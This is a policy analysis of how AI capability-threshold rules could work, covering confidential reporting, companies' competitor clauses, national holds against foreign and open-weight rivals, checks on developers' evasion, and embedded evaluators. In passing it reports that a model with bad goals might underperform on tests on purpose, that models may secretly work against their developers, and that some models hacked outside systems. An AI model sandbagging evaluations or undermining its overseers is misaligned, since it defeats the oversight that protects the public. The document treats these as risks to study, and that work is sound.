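### What the public loses

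Keeping reports confidential deprives people of a warning they could use. A hospital that knows AI can now break into well-defended networks may install updates sooner and check its backups. Employees may want to ask what their company is building, and voters may want a stricter law. A regulator that receives reports in secret can also ignore them, or go easy on a company it likes, without anyone noticing.

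The evidence that a developer would keep quiet under a public reporting rule, and so give no warning at all, is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI disclosed its suspicion about Astra on the day of the finding, though no regulator was waiting to impose a hold. Banks avoided the discount window even when the Fed kept their names secret, so confidentiality doesn't guarantee that companies will come forward. Nobody has tested how much confidentiality would increase reporting by AI developers. A drafter should therefore give up as little public information as possible in return for that increase.

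The regulator can publish what the model can do without revealing the developer's name or methods. This would keep most of the warning's value and spare the developer most of the harm. For example, the regulator could hear from the developer within a day or two, warn exposed organisations within a week, and announce within 30 days that a model had reached the new level, explaining what precautions to take. A longer delay would make sense only if the announcement itself would help attackers, such as by pointing them to an unfixed flaw.

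The developer's name can stay secret until it releases the model or its hold ends. The Fed waits two years before naming discount-window borrowers, but that would be far too long in AI, because Amodei estimates that even the leading Chinese developers would have caught up within a year. The secrecy should end immediately if someone steals the model, the model causes serious harm, or the developer breaks its hold. The developer should be free to announce the news itself at any time.

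A legislative committee should receive the full reports in private so that it can check on the regulator. The public should see how many reports arrived and how long the regulator took to act on them, with the figures delayed if they would identify a developer.

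## When some rivals are not bound: competitor clauses, foreign developers and open-weight models

Equal treatment protects the first developer only against rivals that the regulator can reach. Some rivals work in other countries, and others publish their models for anyone to download, after which no regulator can recall the downloaded copies.

A company that expects to face such rivals can write a competitor clause into its safety policy. The clause lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival has a similar model with weaker safeguards. A government can do much the same by lifting a national hold once foreign developers catch up. Both measures reduce the first-mover penalty by giving up some of the public's protection.

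### How the clauses have changed since 2023

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them judged their own risks partly by comparison with competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic adopted a much broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their first policies and added one in 2025.

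| Company and date of wording | What the rival has done | What the company may do | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Passed a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards against that type of risk | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
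| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Made a similar model publicly available with weaker security | Lower its security level | None |

Google DeepMind's wording was even looser in February 2025, when the company wrote that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September. OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the three, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists them alongside the clause. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause anyway. The clause's wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the whole policy in August 2026.

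Anthropic turned its clause around in February 2026. Until then it had promised safeguards and kept the right to lower them. Now it recommends the strongest safeguards to the whole industry and promises to meet that standard itself only in certain circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes three:

- If Anthropic has a model that crosses its threshold for automating research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
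- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, and will delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but may not delay.

That leaves out a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where a developer that stops alone loses most. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about how its safeguards compare with its competitors'.

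In the three-developer example, suppose A waits voluntarily while it builds its safeguards, but stops waiting when B releases in month 4. A then earns $580m over the year, compared with $340m if it had waited the full six months. B earns $780m instead of $1,140m because it loses its two months of selling alone. A clause like this therefore protects A and shrinks B's reward for skipping the safeguards. However, it also means that two models without adequate safeguards, rather than one, are on sale to the public during those two months.

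### Whether anyone has used a clause

No company is known to have used its clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, and no such announcement is known. Google DeepMind's clause contains no promise to tell anyone if the company uses it.

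This is weak evidence that the clauses are harmless, because a company that can rewrite its policy doesn't need such a clause. Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause by replacing the policy that contained it. Karnofsky (2026), defending the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. A commenter on the post recalled conversations in which Anthropic employees had not described the commitments as depending on competitors.

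GovAI, the research centre that also published Williams and colleagues' brief, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But it worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

A competitor clause can also weaken a statute. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that lowers its safeguards under a clause in its framework may still comply with the law. A legislature that relies on company frameworks should decide whether to accept such clauses, and on what conditions.

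When Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, it was not clearly bound to wait, because its promise to delay applies only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic could hardly claim to have such evidence when its own chief executive says the leading US companies are no more than a few months apart.

On 30 November, Anthropic revealed that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors apparently did not expect a pause to ruin the company, even with its rivals free to continue. But one day's share price is a rough guide, and Anthropic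 had put a new model on sale only three weeks earlier, so a longer pause could affect it very differently.

### The case against competitor clauses

The companies reason that strict safeguards on a model prevent little harm if an equally dangerous model is already available with weak ones. Anthropic's earlier policy called the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards "small", and OpenAI wrote that a rival's action could limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable. They also suggest a motive that none of the policies mentions, which is that safeguards take money and time that a competitor may not be spending.

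Their objection is that a company would have to make three judgements correctly, and has an interest in getting each one wrong.

A company that wants to use a competitor clause must first decide whether the rival's model has crossed the threshold. Companies find this hard even for their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have only published scores, which may come from different tests or overstate what the model can do.

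Then it must decide whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them by using the model. Two companies may also use different methods to reach the same level of protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions:

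- attackers know about the rival's model;
- they can switch to it easily;
- they gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker might know only the more famous model, or find an open-weight one too hard to set up. Two models with different strengths could also do more damage together than either alone.

The companies' argument fits other kinds of risk even less well. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it. If a careless rival has 10 million users and a company with 100 million drops its own safeguards, the number of people exposed rises elevenfold. Each new model also adds to the risk of losing control of one. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

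The argument is strongest for protection against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing one. For this reason, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies compare their security with that of open models. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may use the same comparison to lower their safeguards against misuse.

Even accurate judgements could lead to lower standards. One careless company might prompt several others to weaken their safeguards at once, since none wants to be constrained by measures its competitors have dropped. Standards could also slip gradually. If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5%, and each considers its own increase too small to matter, the total ends up 63% higher.

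OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow this process without setting a minimum level of protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still keep this promise. Preventing that drop would depend on its separate promise not to add meaningful risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept that one.

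Williams and colleagues don't show that any of this erosion has happened. The wording of the policies has loosened since 2023, but the safeguards in use may not have weakened. Anthropic, for instance, still plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its competitors do. Developers also have commercial reasons not to use a competitor clause. Customers may pay more for a model they trust, and a company that recognised a danger, guarded against it and then removed the safeguard would struggle to convince a court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

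A law that binds every domestic developer removes most of the reason for these clauses, since a company can report a careless domestic rival to the regulator instead of relaxing its own safeguards to match. For rivals abroad, the regulator could make the three judgements itself. It could test the foreign model, then relax one specific safeguard for every domestic developer for a few months at a time. A company should not be able to relax its safeguards because a rival is about to catch up, which Anthropic's earlier clause allowed. Until the rival's model exists, the safeguards still keep the ability away from attackers and give defenders time to prepare.

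### How far behind the unbound rivals are

Recent estimates of China's lag mostly fall between four months and a year. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the US lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. That is somewhat shorter than Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months and consistent with the gap of about six months for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model. Its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and try to remove its safeguards. At least for this model, Chinese developers and open-weight models lag by the same amount. A US developer that crosses a threshold in January should therefore expect a freely downloadable model of similar general ability by about July.

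*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an older and more dramatic comparison, in which the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a gap in benchmark scores doesn't convert directly into months of lead. Two models can have nearly the same score because the test has become too easy for both.

All of these figures describe general ability, whereas a capability threshold concerns something specific, such as hacking or weapons. A follower could be six months behind overall but only three months behind in hacking. Before setting the length of a national hold, a regulator should run its own dangerous-capability tests on the best foreign models it can obtain. It can test open-weight models without asking anyone's permission.

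### How long a national hold can last

What US developers lose to foreign rivals depends on what the hold forbids. If US developers may keep training models but not release them, they can keep their technical lead while foreign companies take their customers. If they must stop training, their technical lead shrinks too.

Call the lead at the start L, in months of normal progress. Let v be the follower's speed while the leaders stand still, as a fraction of its usual speed. The lead then lasts

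L ÷ v months.

A follower that relies entirely on its own research keeps its usual speed, so v is 1. One that learns from the leaders slows down when they stop. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to close a lead of four to eight months. That implies a v between one-third and two-thirds.

| Lead at the start | Months until the follower catches up at its usual speed | Months until it catches up at half speed |
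|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 |
| 8 months | 8 | 16 |

A six-month stop in training could therefore leave the United States anywhere from two months behind to five months ahead. Because that range is so wide, a legislature shouldn't fix a long stop in advance. It could authorise two or three months and require the regulator to measure the lead again before each extension.

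Repeated short delays also add up. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to cause a 126-day delay, which would use up the whole lead at the low end of the AI Futures Project's range if Chinese developers kept their usual speed.

The commercial loss can begin before the lead is gone. Suppose A and B are American and must each hold a release for six months, while C is foreign and faces no hold. The table compares their profits over the year with what they would earn if C faced the same hold.

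| When C crosses the threshold | A's loss ($m) | B's loss ($m) | Combined loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 840 | 120 | 960 |
| Month 9 | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Month 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B get identical treatment, so neither is penalized relative to the other, but both lose to C. B's position is odder because it crosses the threshold in month 4, before C, but still reaches the market after C in the first two cases. The penalty that once fell on one company now falls on every company in the country that acted first.

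### Whether a slowdown at home slows the followers

Followers can distil a leader's model, which means training their own model on its answers. They can also adopt methods that US researchers discover, or steal the model itself. The AI Futures Project argues that a domestic slowdown would leave followers with weaker models to distil and less to steal.

The effect could be large. Suppose C would normally cross the threshold in month 6 but works at half speed while A's new model is off the market. By month 6, C has made only three months of progress. A then releases the model, C returns to its usual speed, and C crosses in month 9. The combined loss to A and B falls from $960m to $420m.

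That calculation assumes that nobody steals A's model during the hold. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so if they race ahead, China might steal their most capable models soon after they are built. Pausing to improve security could therefore give the United States a larger lead later. This is a good reason to require better security during a hold, since a developer that keeps training an unreleased model behind weak defences makes the model more worth stealing without protecting its own lead.

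The argument's weak point is v. The estimate of a year is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has tested it with an actual halt. Chinese developers could respond to a US halt by spending more on their own research, which would push v back towards 1. They could also keep distilling the US models already on sale, though they would gain less from this as they caught up.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, supports restraining AI development but accepts that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Amodei wrote in November that stopping AI development was "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In December he backed a pause on condition that it was a verifiable global freeze including China, and warned against delays by the United States alone, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI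 pause on one condition*.

Yet his own proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would begin as a US law. The two positions are consistent if the length of the delay is what matters. Three months would use up at most half of a six-month lead, while an open-ended stop would eventually use up any lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of restraining China. Amodei wants to keep US export controls, which would help here because they can slow a follower regardless of what US developers release.

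Abiri argues that a country should not drop its safety rules to stay ahead. If rivals catch up within months, he says, a country that deregulates gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage, and if every country does the same, all of them end up less safe. This is a strong argument against abolishing safety rules, but it is less useful for deciding how long a hold should last, because the faster rivals catch up, the sooner a hold on domestic companies stops protecting anyone.

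The AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic regulation and adjusting it over time. China might follow the example or become more willing to negotiate later, and US officials would gain experience needed for an international agreement. If China were about to take the lead, US companies could speed up again. In an illustration with admittedly uncertain numbers, the project supposes that careful regulation would cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead.

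Under the same plan, the government could tolerate more risk if China accelerated. This is a competitor clause for a whole country, and it has the weaknesses Williams and colleagues found in the corporate version. Officials would have to judge a foreign model's abilities and safeguards from outside, probably with less information than one US company has about another. Developers would also have a reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat, since a high estimate would end their hold. The regulator should therefore make its own estimate and publish the method.

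A country can't return to full speed overnight, either. If training a new model takes three months, a government that waits until a rival catches up will be behind for at least that long. It has to decide whether to speed up while it still has some of its lead, and uncertainty about the rival's progress is a reason to decide even earlier.

### What a national rule can still reach

A legislature can apply its rule to every model sold in the country, wherever the developer is based. A foreign company would have to wait out the same hold before selling to domestic customers. If half of each company's profit in the example came from the United States, the rule would cut the combined loss from $960m to $480m when C crosses in month 6. US companies would still lose sales abroad.

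Open-weight models are harder to regulate. A regulator can require domestic cloud companies to add safeguards when they offer such a model to customers, but can do little about people who run it privately. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

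A hold on the US leader can't prevent such a release abroad, but the months before it are useful. If an open-weight equivalent appears six months after the first crossing, software companies have six months to fix the flaws that the leader's model can find. A regulator that lifts the hold on the first day because an equivalent is coming gives up that time. Hospitals and power companies could make the best use of that time if they had confidential access to the leader's model, as Anthropic's selected partners had to Mythos Preview.

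A longer hold needs foreign governments to take part. Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification, and proposes moving large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres where inspectors can check that nobody is running a forbidden training job. This is feasible while training needs so many chips. But Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today might take about 3 × 10^25 in a year at the slow end, and less than 2 × 10^24 at the fast end. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, so an agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

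The AI Futures Project thinks a US slowdown could provide about a year of extra time at most, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades. The two governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September 2026. Each country can use it to warn the other about an accident, but not to check that the other has stopped training.

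## Checking for evasion: staying below the line, testing late and keeping models in-house

A developer can escape a duty to report crossing a capability threshold by never officially crossing it, which it can do in four ways.

| What the developer does | Outward signs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stays just under a numerical threshold | Training runs end slightly below the line, although the company has the chips to go further | Add up the computing behind a whole family of models, using data-centre records |
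| Postpones the test | Staff use a model for weeks before anyone evaluates it | Compare the dates in the training logs with the date of the test |
| Tests too weakly to find an ability | Customers or outside researchers soon get far more out of the model than the developer reported | Have an independent evaluator repeat the test with more effort |
| Uses the model internally without releasing it | Research speeds up, or chips are busy with work that neither customers nor known training runs explain | Inspect logs of which models did what work, and interview staff |

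These signs can all have innocent explanations, so they justify an inspection but not a fine. A training run that stops 10% short of California's threshold of 10^26 operations may have used up its budget. As methods improve, a developer could also fall below the threshold without trying to.

Weak testing is the hardest of the four to judge, because testers who put in more effort nearly always find more ability. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said that a very expensive set-up, such as a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make the same model reliable at many software tasks of an hour or more. METR still agreed that the risk was low and did not accuse Anthropic of hiding anything. But if a capability threshold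 had been set at one hour, whether the model was found to have crossed it could have depended on the testing budget.

The model itself may also underperform on purpose. METR disagreed with Anthropic's view that a model with bad goals would have little reason to look weaker than it was, arguing that such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the developer skimped on testing, even if a later test finds much greater capability.

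Outsiders have usually tested models just before release, which makes internal use hard for them to see. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that government testers in the United States and Britain had no way to track models that companies used only for their own research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

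No single check covers all four kinds of evasion, but using several imperfect ones makes detection more likely. With a 30% chance of detection, only a fine above $4.7bn would deter the developer in the earlier example from waiting. Three separate checks with a 30% chance each would catch it 66% of the time, and the necessary fine would fall to about $2.1bn. This only works if the checks fail for different reasons, so three checks that all rely on the developer's own test results are little better than one.

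### How banks behaved near $10bn and $50bn

Banking provides good evidence on companies that stay just under a line, because thousands of banks report their size every quarter. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tied many duties to a bank's total assets. At $10bn, a bank had to run annual stress tests, came under the supervision of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and lost income to a cap on debit-card fees. At $50bn, it faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and stress tests run by the Federal Reserve.

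Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, compared banks near the two thresholds with other banks, before and after the law, and found that banks just below a threshold grew more slowly once the law was in place. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, estimates the cost of crossing from the number of banks that bunched under the thresholds, since a bank gives up growth only if crossing would cost it more. The estimated cost was substantial, but well below what banks had reported. An AI regulator should expect developers to exaggerate the cost of a hold in a similar way.

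An AI regulator could not rely on bunching to detect evasion, because bunching shows up only among many companies. If two of five frontier developers stop just under a compute threshold, that may be a coincidence, so the regulator would have to look at each company's records instead.

How a law measures size also affects how easily a company can stay below the threshold. The cap on debit-card fees depends on a bank's assets on 31 December, while the consumer bureau's supervision begins after four consecutive quarters above $10bn. A bank can trim its balance sheet for one day much more easily than for a year. California's revenue test for AI developers covers a whole calendar year, which makes it hard to evade but slow to take effect. A company that passes $500m in February does not count as large until the following January.

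In May 2018, Congress raised the $50bn line to $250bn. Banks below $100bn escaped the stricter rules at once, and the Fed later set lighter rules for most banks between $100bn and $250bn. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher line in 2015, grew from about $57bn at the end of 2018 to more than $200bn three years later. It failed in March 2023. Most of its growth came from deposits during a technology boom, so the old line might not have slowed that growth much. But the Fed's own review concluded that the looser rules had weakened supervision. Because the Fed averaged a bank's size over four quarters and then phased in the new duties, the bank would not have taken the Fed's stress test until 2024.

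Using an average causes that delay, but it makes the measure harder for companies to manipulate. For AI the delay would be too long, because four quarters is longer than any US developer's lead over the next one. A compute threshold should apply as soon as a training run passes it. To deal with companies that stay just below the threshold, the regulator can give itself the power to test any model within, say, a factor of three of it.

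### Duties that attach to the company

Another answer is to regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, rather than relying on the size of a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and suggest a company's spending on AI research and development as the trigger. Training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability as developers gain more from later training and from letting models reason for longer. Much of the danger also comes from a company's conduct, such as how it uses its models internally and how well it protects them from theft.

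Under such a rule, every company that spends above a set amount has to keep records, admit inspectors and test regularly, so being covered doesn't show that a company is ahead. A developer gains nothing by stopping a training run early, and a model kept in-house falls under the same duties as one on sale.

The regulator needs little access to apply a trigger based on research spending, because accountants already check that spending. It does have to combine the spending of affiliated companies, as California does for revenue. Spending shows which companies to watch but not when one of their models becomes dangerous, so the rule still needs a capability threshold to decide when a hold begins. The spending trigger would also miss a small company that reaches the same capability cheaply, for instance by training on the outputs of a larger company's model.

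### Testing on fixed dates

A fixed testing timetable stops a developer from choosing when to find out that it has crossed the threshold. If a company tests every T months and a crossing is equally likely at any time, the crossing goes unnoticed for at most T months, and for T/2 on average. In the three-developer example, quarterly tests would reveal A's crossing by month 3, before B could report in its place, but tests every six months would not.

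Testing at fixed intervals works less well when progress speeds up, because models improve more between tests. If METR's best estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in three months as it used to make in six. Google DeepMind addressed this problem in its first framework, in 2024, by aiming to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) as well as after every three months of fine-tuning. A rule can require a test after a set increase in effective compute or a set period of time, whichever comes first.

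To check that a developer is keeping to the testing timetable, an inspector needs the training logs and a list of every model the developer is running, including unreleased ones. Otherwise the developer could meet the timetable by testing only its second-best model. Tests done on time can still be too weak to show what a model can do. An independent evaluator could repeat a few of them each year, on dates the developer can't predict and with as much effort as the developer puts into getting good results for its customers.

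### What employees can report

Employees may know about all four kinds of evasion, and a regulator can hear from them without having access to the company. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job, if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But engineers outside the safety teams may be the first to notice that a test keeps being delayed, and the law's special protection does not cover all of them.

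An internal channel also fails if managers already know about the problem, so staff with safety warnings need someone outside the company to take them to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

A regulator can question developers and their staff instead of waiting for someone to come forward. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments interview or survey technical staff. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents behind it. A regulator could ask every developer the same question each quarter and punish false answers. A developer that thought an employee might speak up would also have more reason to disclose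 late in return for a reduced penalty.

But employees can report only what they know. If nobody has run the decisive test, they can report that it is overdue, but not that the model would have failed it.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores for perplexity, the measure of text prediction that it wants all developers to share. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main scores. They are logarithms, and the last column converts them into a number of equally likely options, assuming natural logarithms.

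| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equivalent number of options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

These small differences separate a chatbot from a model that produces new mathematics. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

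A regulator that tracked only perplexity would have missed much of the progress so far, because the measure covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of the improvement came from later training and the shift to models that reason before they answer.

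Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because companies differ in how they divide text into tokens, the chunks a model reads. Suppose two models find a passage equally hard to predict, with a total loss of 100. If one splits it into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity, or loss per token, is 1.0. If the other splits it into 125, its score is 0.8, and it looks more advanced than GPT-4. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that ignores this difference would bind Anthropic first. Anthropic could then face a first-mover penalty without being first. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment was not hard.

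The choice of text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Rivals can't run the same test without that code, and a model trained on similar code would have an advantage. An auditor would need to keep a large collection of unpublished text that no developer had trained on, and run it through each company's model as it stood before later training, a version that developers rarely release.

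A developer could also worsen its perplexity score on purpose. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it would be easy to raise perplexity while hardly harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thought most other measures were easier to game, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be trivial. Keeping the text secret makes such sabotage harder. The safest policy is to require a full test of dangerous abilities when perplexity suddenly improves, and never to exempt a developer from that test because of a poor score.

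Publishing the scores also has a drawback. Pachocki (2026) accepts in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". A week later, Don't Worry About the Vase was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, so OpenAI had shared its position without learning its rivals'. No company would have to go first if they all sent their scores to an auditor on the same day.

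### Evaluators inside companies and the White House accord

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for all four kinds of evasion at once, because the evidence is in the training logs, test records and internal conversations. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and called this the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down.

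The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
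3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers sets a capability threshold, a date for testing or a duty to tell the government when a model crosses a threshold. The accord creates no legal requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the accord as completing the task, Basu reports, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord treats the six companies alike, so it adds no first-mover penalty among them. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on common tests.

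Anthropic opened its offices to METR two weeks later. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and reports early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

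How much that restriction matters depends on what Anthropic removes. In 2025, METR found Anthropic's redactions fairly small and reasonable. In METR's November 2026 assessment, the redactions covered most of the strongest evidence. A regulator with a legal duty of secrecy could read the full version. The public could then rely on someone other than the evaluator the company chose.

OpenAI has a narrower arrangement. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access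 Altman promised in September.

The assessments' limited scope is the main problem for a threshold rule. The first assessments cover how models behave and how well OpenAI's safeguards work, but not whether a test came late or whether a model has crossed a threshold. An assessor who can see one training run may also know nothing about another.

Apollo's terms on publication are better and worth copying. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

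Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it has close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses the ties itself, and they are hard to avoid in a small field, though an accountant with similar ties might have to step aside. More funding could solve the staffing problem. The power to withdraw access is the most serious problem for a rule about evasion, because a developer with something to hide could end the arrangement just when it mattered. A statute could remove that power by requiring developers to grant access and letting the regulator choose and pay the evaluators. Amodei has since included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation.

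Even permanent access is not enough if nobody acts on what the evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Silicon Valley Bank had such supervisors, and according to the Fed's review, they identified serious weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator who discovers an overdue test should therefore be able to report it directly to the regulator, which should have the power to order the test within days.

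## A complete rule tested on three developers

Inspections work best when a developer loses little by being honest, and how much it loses depends on the rest of the rule. The three-developer example compares whole rules by their effect on the leader's profit. Its figures are illustrative, so they can show how the rules rank and why, but they don't predict any real company's losses.

### What A and B earn under each rule

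As before, A, B and C cross the threshold in months 0, 4 and 9, and a developer earns $300m a month when it is the only seller, $120m when it has one rival and $60m when it has two. Under each rule below, every developer pays $200m for safeguards.

| Rule | Release months (A, B, C) | A's profit over 12 months ($m) | B's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hold of six months | 6, 10, 15 | 4 × 300 + 2 × 120 − 200 = 1,240 | 2 × 120 − 200 = 40 |
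| Six months for A, three for followers | 6, 7, 12 | 300 + 5 × 120 − 200 = 700 | 5 × 120 − 200 = 400 |
| Common date in month 6 | 6, 6, 9 | 3 × 120 + 3 × 60 − 200 = 340 | 3 × 120 + 3 × 60 − 200 = 340 |
| Common date, with A two months ahead | 6, 8, 9 | 2 × 300 + 120 + 3 × 60 − 200 = 700 | 120 + 3 × 60 − 200 = 100 |

Developer A loses $1,640m under a first-only rule. It would lose $740m of that under the equal hold too, and the other $900m comes from being singled out.

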